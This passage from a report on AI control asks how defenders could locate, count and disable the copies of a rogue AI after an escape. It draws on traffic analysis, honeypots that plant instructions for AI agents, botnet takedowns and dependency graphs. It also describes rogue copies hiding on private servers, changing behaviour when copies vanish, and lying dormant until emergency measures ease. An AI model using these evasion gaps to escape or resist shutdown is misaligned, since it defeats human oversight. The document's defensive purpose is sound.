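Scans are more useful when they record what is on each server. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) describes how the security firm Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address instead of a named website. This is the closest these scans come to showing a copy being moved, although ordinary criminals would leave the same trace. If one address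 had supplied hundreds of servers, investigators could start with that address.

The open servers could also help a rogue AI that has no weights of its own. Its harness could send requests to a stranger's model, with no company reading them. About 48% of the hosts SentinelLABS studied advertised models that can operate tools, and some 5,000 capable hosts were reachable 87% of the time. Sysdig describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker ran a hacking tool on somebody else's open Ollama server, so there was no bill or customer account to trace. Defenders with a list of open servers could at least warn the owners.

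### Recognising an AI through encryption

Chatbots usually send their answers a few characters at a time. Encryption scrambles each piece but leaves its approximate size and timing visible, and these vary with the answer. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or used this to guess a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings.

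The classifiers did very well. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 of the 28 models, a classifier could catch 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on that topic.

They advise caution about this projection, and a rough calculation shows why. If a test raises no false alarms in n innocent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test set, that allows

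3 ÷ 11,716 ≈ 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations.

The classifier would catch an average of 0.2 real ones in the same 10,000, so as few as 1 alarm in 14 might be correct. The true share could be much higher, but finding out would require testing the classifier on far more innocent traffic.

Later work by Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) comes closer to what defenders need. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, they recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models and identified the right model 97.7% of the time. However, their classifier only had to choose among those ten models, all of which it had already seen, and had no option for an unknown model or for non-AI traffic such as a video call. In a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93% to about 70%. The researchers think the classifier recognises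 the whole serving system, not just the model, so if a copy moved to different hardware, its traffic might no longer match the sample.

The best evidence on recognising harmful behaviour comes from Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 sessions of AI agents, 416 of which involved hacking tasks or other misuse, and tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but a program that labelled every session innocent would also have scored 90%, because the test set had 189 innocent sessions and 20 malicious ones. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious sessions.

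One of the better methods, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 innocent ones. At that rate, a network carrying a million innocent agent sessions a day would produce about 10,600 false alarms. Some methods raised no false alarms, but they caught only 4 to 6 of the malicious sessions, and 189 sessions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. All the traffic in the test came from AI agents, while a real network carries mostly other traffic, some of it from programs that behave like agents. When Canale and Soulis tried two simple rules based only on a program's connections and the commands it ran, both flagged every ordinary program they had built to mimic an agent.

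Defenders may also lose this evidence as AI companies protect their users' privacy. The technique that could expose a rogue AI could also show a government which citizens are asking a chatbot about protests or abortion. McDonald and Bar Or reported it to the companies as a security flaw, and OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random padding to their answers. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk for now. The padding would also make a defender's classifier less accurate. A rogue copy on its own server might not use padding, but the defender would then have to find its traffic among all the other traffic on the internet.

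### Decoys that AI agents might attack

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks easy to break into. Ordinary users have no reason to visit one, so its owner doesn't have to pick attackers out of normal traffic. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes honeypots that Palisade Research placed at ten internet addresses. They sent visitors hidden instructions addressed to language models. A simple attack script would ignore these, while a person might follow them but would need time to read and type. A visitor that followed the instructions and replied within about 1.7 seconds was therefore probably an AI agent.

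In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 possible AI agents. One visitor that followed the instructions often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a human. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed a total of 16.6 million interactions. Fourteen visitors had followed the instructions, and three of them had also replied quickly enough to suggest an AI rather than a human.

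Nobody knows how many of the fourteen were AI agents. But even if none were, the test would have raised fewer than one false alarm per million interactions, which is few enough to investigate. Decoys raise far fewer false alarms than scans or traffic analysis.

Decoys do much worse on coverage. An AI that attacked a million IPv4 addresses at random would have about a 0.3% chance of hitting one of ten decoys. Palisade improved the odds by listing its decoys on search engines that hackers use, but an AI with a particular target would still have no reason to visit them. A fake password planted inside Hugging Face's network would have had a better chance of catching the July agents, which were collecting credentials there.

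The hidden instructions are also becoming less reliable as developers train models to ignore them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, instead built decoy services that give visitors fake credentials only after they supply information, such as a written reason for the request, whose wording helps to identify the model. In laboratory tests, the method identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. All the visitors in these tests were AI agents, so the results don't show how often the method would misclassify a person or a script as one.

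Other decoys pose as AI servers that anyone can use. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes one that ran for 84 days. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026, similar decoys caught three operators using them to power hacking tools or agents. These decoys are promising for catching an AI that borrows other people's models, because the harness sends its requests straight to the defender, who can read what the agent is trying to do. All three cases involved human operators, though, not a rogue AI.

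### Why no one can see the whole route

Suppose a copy on a rented server in Helsinki attacks a hospital in Ohio through a hacked router in Brazil. The hospital's logs show only the router's address. The router's internet provider may have a flow record showing its connection to the Helsinki server, and the Finnish hosting company knows which customer rents that server. Investigators need to get all three sets of records before anyone deletes them.

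The time investigators have to check traffic records varies widely. Many companies keep detailed records for weeks or a few months, since storage costs money. Australia requires telecom companies to keep certain records for two years. The EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled against laws that make companies keep everybody's traffic data, and the United States has no general requirement to keep records of internet traffic. OpenAI took about three months to disclose its agents' May misuse of Hugging Face, so a network operator that deletes its records after 60 days would already have deleted those from the time of the misuse.

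Privacy law also limits who may see the records. American internet companies can usually share customer records (though not the contents of messages) with other companies. They generally need a legal order before giving these records to the government, unless someone's life is in danger. European law usually treats internet addresses as personal data. It allows companies to process them for network security, but a cautious lawyer may want to review each request first.

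Several arrangements exist to speed things up:

| Arrangement | What it provides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Indicator Sharing (United States) | Suspicious addresses and file signatures, sent from computer to computer | Minutes |
| Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation | Reports of exposed or infected machines, sent to network owners | Daily |
| EU security directive (NIS2) | Warnings of serious incidents from important companies to authorities | 24 hours for the first warning, 72 for a fuller one |
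| EU electronic evidence rules, from August 2026 | Customer and traffic data for criminal cases | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Contacts on call day and night who can have data preserved abroad | Fast for preserving data, slow for obtaining it |

The fastest channel for sharing indicators carries the least detail, and fewer organisations have been using it. The US Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The law that protects American companies from lawsuits over such sharing lapsed for six weeks in late 2025, and Congress then renewed it for a few months.

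Getting preserved data from another country usually requires a formal request between governments. In 2013 a White House review group estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. China, India and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention, and India was one of the four countries in Palisade's copying experiment. Each new machine in that experiment took under an hour on average, so even if the first answer arrived at the EU's eight-hour emergency deadline, a single chain of copies could have reached eight more machines by then.

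Informal contact can be much quicker. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations within about a day once OpenAI got in touch.

### Following the trail from one host

Network records help most once investigators have found one host. Suppose they find a copy on an accountant's server, and the server's internet provider has a month of flow records. The records show that the server contacted 3,000 addresses. Most belong to services that thousands of other customers also use, such as software-update sites, so investigators set those aside and sort the remaining 50 by how much data they exchanged with the server. One machine sent the server 14 GB the night before the copy started running. Over the next two days, the server sent 14 GB to each of two other machines. The copy probably came from the first machine and probably spread to the other two.

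Deep Fingerprinting becomes useful at this stage because, at its error rate, it would produce fewer than one false alarm on average among those 50 addresses. The July investigations also started from single clues, such as a stolen key.

Copies are harder to trace if each one downloads its weights from a public website, because then no large transfer connects one host to another. They are also harder to trace if they exchange messages through a public service, as the July agents did. Investigators would then need that service's logs. A list of every visitor to a busy website would be useless, but if the copies all read the same obscure file, the service might be able to name the few dozen addresses that had opened it.

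## How could defenders know they had found every copy?

Investigators who follow the trail from one host to the next will eventually stop finding new hosts. Either they have found every copy, or some copies have no visible link to the known ones. Even on its own computers, OpenAI took six days after its July shutdown to find a checkpoint it had missed.

Defenders can't prove they have found every copy, but they can estimate how many they have missed by searching in more than one way. The best evidence on how well this works comes from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Police, companies and academics have hunted botnets for many years and have often published their counts.

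### How defenders take over a botnet

In a centrally run botnet, every hijacked computer, or bot, contacts a server that the criminals run to collect instructions and hand over whatever it has stolen, so those servers are the weak point. Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026) covers a Dutch case from May in which 200 servers managed the whole network, about 85,000 devices each. Police seized several of the servers, and the hosting provider took the botnet offline.

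In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass instructions to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Each bot keeps a list of some of the others, called its peers. Sality, one such botnet, ran for 23 years.

Sinkholing means redirecting the bots to a server that the defenders run. With a centralized botnet, defenders can take over the domain names that the bots look up. With a peer-to-peer botnet, they replace the entries in the bots' peer lists with their server's address. This cuts the criminals off from the bots and lets the defenders count them by logging each one that connects.

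Defenders can also count the bots in a peer-to-peer botnet without taking it over. A crawler requests one bot's peer list, then the peer list of every bot on it, and continues until it finds no new bots. A sensor is a machine that poses as a bot and waits for others to contact it. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, tried both methods on seven botnets over the same 24 hours. They had deployed the sensors three weeks earlier so that the bots would have time to discover them.

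In the larger of two Sality networks, the crawler found 22,351 internet addresses and the sensor found 912,090, about 41 times as many. A crawler can reach only machines that accept incoming connections. Rossow and colleagues estimated that 60 to 87% of the listed machines in the botnets they crawled were behind routers, firewalls or similar barriers. Those machines still contact other bots, so a sensor can detect them. Defenders who had only a crawler could have cleaned every machine on their list and left about 98% of the network running.

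### Addresses are not machines

Most counts of infected machines are counts of IP addresses, and the two numbers can differ widely. The bots in Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, used the date to work out which domain names to contact, and its operators did not register all of those names in advance. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues registered some of the names first and used them to run a sinkhole for ten days, until the operators sent out an update that changed the names (*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009).

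Each Torpig bot sent an identifier based mainly on its hard disk, so the researchers could count machines directly. They found 182,800 machines, which had used 1,247,642 IP addresses, almost seven each. Counting addresses would have counted a machine again whenever its internet provider gave it a new one.

Counting addresses over a shorter period mostly avoids counting the same machine several times. Within a single hour, the numbers of addresses and machines differed by only 1.3%, because the bots reported every 20 minutes and few changed address in that time. But only about 49,000 machines, roughly a quarter of the total, were online in an average hour, and a short count misses every machine that is switched off. Both short and long counts can also miss machines that share an address, such as the computers in one office.

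The figures for Sality show how easily people confuse these counts. CrowdStrike sinkholed the botnet on August 31, 2026, with help from police in several countries. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports over 15,000 infected machines. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted up to a million machines at the botnet's peak and more than 11 million addresses over its lifetime, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026) instead reports more than 11 million infected devices, apparently treating each address as a device.

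There is no standard rate for converting a count of IP addresses into a count of machines. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) counts the victims of StealC, a program that steals passwords, in three ways over nearly a year: 352,906 computer names, 384,781 hardware identifiers and 364,057 addresses. The highest figure is only 9% above the lowest, probably because a password thief can finish its work in one session, while a Torpig bot kept reporting as its address changed, so one machine could be counted under several addresses.

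Sometimes defenders know only roughly how many devices are infected. When police disrupted the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets in March 2026, Akamai (2026), a company that helped, cited an estimate of 1 million to 4 million devices. From that estimate alone, defenders who had cleaned 1 million devices couldn't have told whether they had finished or had as many as 3 million left.

Servers in data centres usually keep their addresses for a long time, so miscounting would be a bigger problem with a rogue AI spread over home devices than with one on rented servers.

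### What earlier takedowns missed

Conficker, a program that spread itself between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Infected machines tried 250 domain names a day, and its operators needed to control only one of them to send new instructions. An informal alliance of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, tried to register or block every name first. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that two small errors in March 2009 let the operators reach some of the infected machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US government, reports that nearly a million computers received a new version, which tried 50,000 names a day. Blocking 99.9% of those names would still leave 50 open.

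After that, the group largely kept the operators out. It did much worse at cleaning the infected machines, which its members called their biggest failure. Six years later nearly a million computers were still infected, and Asghari and colleagues found no sign that national clean-up centres had sped up the cleaning. Their count also missed some infected machines because firewalls stopped them from reaching the sinkhole.

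GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole from bank accounts, combined several designs. Its bots used peer lists and a layer of relays, and a bot that lost touch with its peers could fall back on 1,000 new domain names each week (Shadowserver, 2014). Defenders had to cover all of these routes together, or bots cut off from one could have returned through another. The defenders took over the botnet on May 30, 2014. In July, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that "all or nearly all" of the active infected computers contacted only the defenders' server.

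That is about as close to complete as botnet takedowns come, but the claim covers only active computers. An infected laptop that was switched off for those weeks would not be counted. Infections had fallen by 31%, so more than two-thirds of the machines still carried the program, though it could no longer reach the botnet's owners.

The clean-up of Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, was more thorough but ended worse. Police took control of its servers in January 2021 and identified the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, according to the Justice Department. On April 25, 2021, they made the infected computers uninstall it. Emotet returned that November because a different botnet, TrickBot, was installing new copies on machines it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement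 mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

The police may well have removed Emotet from nearly every computer that had it. But the operators were still free, and they had a way back through machines that had no Emotet on them during the cleanup. Even a complete list of computers infected with Emotet would not have included those machines.

It is too early to say whether Sality has gone for good. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike considers the botnet irrecoverable. Rossow and colleagues found no backup channel when they studied Sality, but warned that other programs it had already installed might be able to restore contact. Sality has been quiet for only three months, and Emotet came back after almost ten.

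### Estimating how many are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have missed many fish. Defenders can use this method, called capture-recapture, with two searches for hosts.

Suppose one search finds 400 hosts, a second finds 300, and 60 hosts appear in both. The second search found 60 of the 400 hosts already known, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the hosts, its 300 must be 15% of the total:

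total = 400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000.

Together the searches found 640 different hosts (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 are still missing. Chance variation in the overlap alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,600 to 2,400.

The measurements by Rossow and colleagues allow the same sum on a real botnet. For Zeus, the family that became known as GameOver Zeus, their crawler found 63,976 addresses, their sensor found 193,495, and 55,989 were in both lists:

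total = 63,976 × 193,495 ÷ 55,989 ≈ 221,000.

Together, the two lists hold 201,482 different addresses, about 91% of the estimate. This again counts addresses rather than machines. Zeus bots also had identifiers, and the sensor recorded only about 140,000 of those during the day.

The 91% is probably too high. The calculation assumes that a host found by one search is no more likely than any other host to turn up in the second. But a bot that was online all day and had many peers was easy for both the crawler and the sensor to find. Such hosts increase the overlap between the two searches, which makes the estimated total too low.

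The effect can be large. Suppose there are 2,000 hosts, 500 easy to find and 1,500 hard. The first search finds 300 easy hosts and 100 hard ones, and the second finds 200 easy and 100 hard. The totals are 400 and 300, as before, but the expected overlap is now 127 instead of 60, so the estimated number of hosts is only about 950. Defenders would think they had found 60% of the hosts when they had found 29%.

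The estimate will be too high if the two searches look in different places. If one covers mostly rented servers and the other mostly home computers, few hosts will turn up in both. The overlap will also shrink if owners clean some hosts and the AI takes over new ones between the searches. Running both searches at the same time helps, because the set of infected machines can change quickly. The Zeus botnet gained up to 25,000 new machines a day.

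No adjustment can account for hosts that neither search can detect. If the first example had another 1,000 copies on private servers that don't answer scans and whose owners share no records, the true total would be 3,000. The searches would still find 400 and 300 hosts with 60 in common, so the estimate would still be 2,000. It would be the same with a million hidden copies. The investigators at OpenAI had the same problem with any agents that never used the main message board.

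A third search can show whether the first two tended to find the same hosts, and a good statistician can then correct for that. The third search helps most if it would miss hosts for a different reason than the first two. For example, if the first two relied on network traffic, the third could be a physical inspection of a building. The calculation still includes no data on hosts that all three searches miss.

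### The chance of finding all of them

Suppose defenders are very good and find each copy with probability 0.99. If the searches for different copies succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each copy:

5 copies: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

100 copies: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they will miss an average of one in 100. To have a 95% chance of finding all 100, they would need a 99.95% chance of finding each one, assuming each search succeeds or fails independently.

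Treating each copy's discovery as independent of the others is a strong assumption. Copies with the same set-up may all be visible to the same search or all invisible to it. Suppose a rogue AI has 100 copies, each with a 99% chance of being found. At one extreme, defenders find all of them 99% of the time and none of them 1% of the time. At the other, the AI always keeps exactly one copy where defenders can't look, and each copy is equally likely to be that one, so defenders never find them all.

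| Number of copies | Defenders find all or none | Independent | Defenders never miss more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 95.1% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 0% |

The assumption makes little difference for five copies. With a hundred, defenders who have a 99% chance of finding each copy could have almost any chance of finding them all, depending on the assumption. In the bottom row, the average number missed is always one, but in the first column that average comes from a small risk of missing all hundred.

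The chance of finding each copy may also fall during the search. If the first removals alert the remaining copies, defenders might have a 99% chance of finding each of the first 50 but only a 90% chance of finding each of the other 50. Their chance of finding all 100 would then be about 0.3%.

A second search that independently finds 99% of the copies the first one missed would raise the chance of finding all 100 from 37% to 99%. It wouldn't help if it had the same blind spot as the first.

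Defenders also need evidence for the 99% figure. They could set up harmless test copies without telling the searchers where, then count how many the searchers find. If the searchers found all 300 test copies, their true detection rate for copies like those would very likely be at least 99%. The test would show much less about copies that a rogue AI had set up in its own way.

### Weights that nobody has started

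All of these counts rely on hosts that communicate. A stored set of weights sends nothing and doesn't respond to scans until something starts it, so neither search in a capture-recapture estimate can find it.

Waiting for a stored copy to reveal itself works only if the copy starts running fairly often. Suppose it starts at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance that it doesn't start in 90 days is e⁻³, or 5%, so three months without any sign of it would be good evidence that no such copy exists. If it starts once a year on average, that chance is 78%, and the same three months would be weak evidence. An AI that waited for the authorities to relax their emergency measures, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario, would not start at random, so these probabilities would not apply to it.

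Owners who cooperate can search their own disks. If defenders have the original weights, they can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file and look for matches. A version shrunk to fewer bits per parameter would have a different fingerprint, so owners should also look for any very large file that nobody can explain. Looking for large files would work well for a one-terabyte file on a company server, less well for a 15 GB file on a home computer full of games, and not at all on an encrypted disk that nobody has the key to.

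Investigators can also use the transfer records that helped them trace copies from one host to the next to check for stored copies that are inactive. If the records are complete and investigators can explain every transfer large enough to contain the weights, that is better evidence that they found every copy than months without detected activity. This check would miss a copy that someone carried away on a portable drive.

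A file also needs a person, a timer or some other running program to start it, so a tiny program on an otherwise clean machine can matter as much as the weights. One of the July agents stopped but left a small program running.

Searching for stored weights makes sense only if the weights are secret. Any copy of an unreleased model outside its developer's computers is suspicious. But if a rogue AI runs on an open model, the same file is on thousands of innocent people's computers. Defenders would have to look instead for running agents, and for saved notes and instructions that would let a new copy continue where the last one stopped.

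### Where an AI differs from a botnet

Defenders would have a better chance of finding every copy of a large model than every bot in a botnet. A bot can run on almost any computer, but each copy of the trillion-parameter model described earlier needs about two eight-GPU servers, so there would probably be far fewer copies to find. If defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, they have a 95% chance of finding all of them when there are five, and a 37% chance when there are a hundred. Defenders could also check places instead of counting copies. If a hosting company has 300 servers that could run the model and inspectors have examined all 300, they don't need to estimate how many copies they missed there. Defenders would lose most of this advantage against a small model that runs on home devices.

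Emotet also had people who wanted to bring it back. If defenders removed every running copy of a rogue AI and every stored set of secret weights, nobody would be left to rebuild it, unless human helpers had kept a copy.

Other differences favour the AI. Bots are easy to count because they regularly check for commands. Torpig's bots contacted their server every 20 minutes, and Sality's contacted their peers every 40. A sinkhole intercepts these contacts, which both reveals the bots and makes them harmless. A copy with its own weights and harness doesn't need outside commands, and it may never contact another copy. Defenders could sinkhole the simpler programs it had planted on other machines, but the copy itself would keep working.

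The copies may also differ from one another. All the bots in a family run nearly the same program, so researchers who take one apart can recognise the rest until the operators send out an update. Torpig's operators took ten days to do that after Stone-Gross and colleagues gained control, for reasons the researchers never learned. A rogue AI could notice that its copies were disappearing and, within minutes, change how the others behaved. The agents in Palisade's experiments set up their copies differently from run to run, even though they had no reason to hide. A search that finds 99% of the copies resembling those already caught could find a much smaller share of the copies that don't.

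## Can defenders work out what the copies depend on?

Defenders with a list of hosts know which machines run the copies, but not which of them would stop together if a power grid or cloud company failed. They can't reliably infer this from location, since copies on different continents may rely on the same login system. Defenders need to know these shared dependencies to stop many copies at once, or to judge what the AI would lose by carrying out a threat.

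| What copies could share | How distant copies could come to share it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Power region | Data centres in two cities or countries draw on one grid | Data-centre operators and grid companies |
| Cloud login system | A provider checks logins for many regions in just one of them | The cloud provider |
| Payment account | One card or wallet pays several hosting companies | The bank, card company or exchange |
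| Domain-name provider | Copies use web addresses that one company looks after | Anyone, from public records |
| Hosted model | Harnesses in several countries send requests to one company's model | The model company |

Outsiders can check only the domain-name row themselves. They have to ask a company about the other rows, and no single company could fill in the whole table.

### The smallest sets of failures

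Engineers draw dependencies as a graph, with a line from each component to whatever it needs. Some components need everything they are linked to, such as a server that needs both power and a network. Others need only one of several things, such as a building with two power feeds. A cut set is a group of failures that together would stop the whole system. It is minimal if leaving out any one of those failures would keep the system running. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) gives the example of a cloud supplier and a login service that an attacker would have to compromise together.

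Suppose defenders have found three running copies. Each needs its own server and the local grid. Copies A and B are on the north grid and copy C is on the south grid. Ignoring backup generators for now:

- A stops if server A or the north grid fails.
- B stops if server B or the north grid fails.
- C stops if server C or the south grid fails.

There are four minimal sets of failures that stop all three:

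1. the north grid and the south grid
2. the north grid and server C
3. server A, server B and the south grid
4. servers A, B and C

On this map, the AI would lose two of its three copies by disabling the north grid, and everything by disabling both grids.

Now suppose a fourth copy, D, is running on a west grid and defenders haven't found it. None of the four sets affects D, so none stops the AI any more. Each would need one more failure, either the west grid or server D, which makes eight minimal sets. Defenders who don't know about D would still list the original four and think that losing the other two grids would stop the AI.

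A missing link can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose there is no copy D, but copy C can't work without a login server on the north grid. Then all three copies would stop if the north grid alone failed.

| What really exists | Copies left if the north grid fails | Copies left if the north and south grids fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only what is on the map | C | None |
| The map, plus copy D on the west grid | C and D | D |
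| The map, but C also needs a server in the north | None | None |

The defenders' map is the same in every row, but the AI could survive attacking the north grid in only two of the three cases. Defenders can be more confident about the minimum loss. If A and B really need the north grid and have no backup, its failure will stop at least those two, whatever else the AI has.

Connected power networks don't always fail together. The blackout that cut power across Spain and Portugal in April 2025 barely touched France, although the French and Spanish networks are connected. Defenders would have to know how far a particular failure is likely to spread as well as which network supplies each building.

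A real graph could have thousands of components, and finding every minimal set exactly would take too long. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) uses random sampling instead. A program marks random components as failed, checks whether the system would stop, and repeats this many times. For a network with 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, the program found about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours.

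The calculation is manageable, but collecting the data is harder. Zhai's tools inferred network links from traffic and listed each server's hardware and software, which requires access to the servers. Zhai also considered power supplies but found no systematic way to collect data on them with widely available tools. That is a serious gap for defenders trying to judge a threat to a grid.

### Owners often misjudge their own systems

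Cloud companies rarely tell customers who their suppliers are. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes a hypothetical business that stores its data with two cloud companies for safety. Both buy their network connections from the same third company, so the business loses both stores when that company fails. Something similar happened in Dublin, where a storm disabled a local power source and its backup generator. Zhai reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region were both down for many hours. A rogue AI renting from two providers would also have difficulty finding out whether they share a supplier, so it could misjudge how much it would lose in an attack.

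The cloud companies can be wrong too, even though they have the plans and can inspect the equipment. In October 2025, two automatic updaters at Amazon Web Services (AWS) got out of sync, and one deleted every internet address for DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because many other services relied on the database. It also stopped the messaging app Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

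Some of the failures were far from Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region could not query Redshift, a data-analysis service, with one common type of login. The software looked up each user's groups through a service in Virginia, which AWS describes as a defect. A customer in Tokyo would have had little reason to list Virginia as a dependency. AWS's customer-support site switched successfully to its backup in another region, but a system holding account data then returned incorrect responses and locked customers out.

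A month later Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The larger file crashed the software that routed traffic. The outage lasted from 11:20 to 17:06 UTC on November 18, though most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare had put its own bot check on the login page of its customer dashboard, so when the check failed, most customers could not log in to change their settings.

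Backup systems can share a weakness. On October 20, 2026, an underground cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London. The generators had two controllers in case one failed, but Google Cloud (2026) reports that both ran the same logic and read the same sensors. The sensors detected voltage on a second power feed, which engineers had disconnected from the building for repairs, so neither controller started the generators. The batteries ran out, and customers had problems for just over six hours. Two other zones in the region never lost power but also had errors, partly because their control software relied on components in the zone that had lost power.

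Microsoft had a larger failure the next month, when Microsoft 365 went down at 16:20 UTC on November 12 for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on the company's preliminary report, describes two independent gateway systems for network traffic. When the messaging service Teams had a problem, its traffic moved to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service, and its software had a hidden fault. As servers failed, their work moved to the remaining servers and overwhelmed those too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding, and the separation between regions had failed to contain the problem. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) concludes that without the fault, the service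 could have handled the extra traffic and the reduced capacity.

A dependency graph drawn before Teams switched to its backup would have shown email and Teams on separate gateways, because the link between them appeared only after the switch. Similarly, a rogue AI could move its work when it loses a host, so a graph that was accurate when defenders drew it could be out of date after their first action.

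These failures are famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often owners are wrong. Many backups work. During the London power failure, for example, one of Google's data-processing services moved new batch jobs out of the affected zone within about a minute. But Zhai cites a Google estimate that close to 37% of failures in its storage system were correlated, and adds that Google had no tools to identify these correlations systematically. If owners with full access miss important links, outsiders mapping a rogue AI's dependencies will probably miss more.

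### Cutting a service to see what stops

Defenders can also find dependencies by experiment. A provider with the legal authority could suspend an account or block a network link for an hour while investigators watch the known hosts. If activity stops on hosts A and B but continues on host C, then A and B probably depend on that account or link.

They might have gone quiet by coincidence, however. During the Cloudflare outage, the company's status page also went down, although another company hosted it and it did not depend on Cloudflare at all. Some of the engineers took this as a sign that somebody was attacking both, and suspected the Aisuru botnet. Repeating the test helps. If a host goes quiet for unrelated reasons in 5% of hours, the chance that it does so in three separate one-hour tests is

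0.05³ = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

But three tests also give the AI three chances to notice that someone is investigating and to move its copies elsewhere.

If a copy keeps running after defenders cut off one service, it may still depend on what that service provides, because it may have a second supplier. Defenders would have to cut off both suppliers at once to see the effect, and 20 services make 190 possible pairs to test.

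The copy may also need the service but keep running without it for a while. In October 2025 a data centre in Barcelona lost its grid power and switched to generators. ITLDC's *Utility Power Disturbance* (2025) reports that the site had fuel for more than 30 hours and that customers' equipment was unaffected. If investigators had cut the grid power there for a day, they could have wrongly concluded that a copy in the building didn't need it.

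| What defenders cut | What keeps a copy going | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Batteries, then generators | About 5 minutes on Google's London batteries; over 30 hours on Barcelona's generators |
| Login system | Sessions that are already open | Until the session expires; existing sessions on Cloudflare's login service survived its failure |
| Ability to start new servers | Servers that are already running | Indefinitely, unless one breaks; AWS's kept going throughout 14 hours of trouble |
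| Domain-name service | Saved copies of earlier lookups | Often minutes or hours |
| Payment account | Credit until the next bill | Up to several weeks |

Some effects of an outage appear only after the service is back. During the AWS outage, the login credentials of some Redshift machines expired, and the system tried to replace those machines but couldn't start new ones. AWS didn't restore the last of them until 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 25 hours after it had repaired the database's addresses. A one-hour test of the database would probably have missed this chain of dependencies.

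The timing of a power failure can be just as confusing. *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026), from Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, describes a failure during maintenance in March 2026. The batteries on one feed ran down, faulty switching followed, and several racks lost power. An outside observer would have had trouble telling whether one of those racks stopped because of the original power cut or the faulty switching.

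Bystanders suffer most from these experiments. In July 2026 the power supply to a data centre in the Netherlands dipped for 3 milliseconds. A protective breaker tripped, the cooling failed, and Google Cloud (2026) lost several services there for nearly 15 hours. Defenders therefore can't assume that a brief cut will cause only a brief outage. Work that moves away from the cut can also overload other systems, as it did at Microsoft and in London. Some systems that never depended on the service will then stop too, which harms more people and makes the results misleading.

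A cloud-wide test could also hurt the people trying to stop the AI. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists police departments, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by Microsoft's November outage. Suspending one customer's account is much safer than interrupting a service that thousands of customers use. The suspension would show whether a copy needs that account, but not whether it needs the power grid or the provider's login system.

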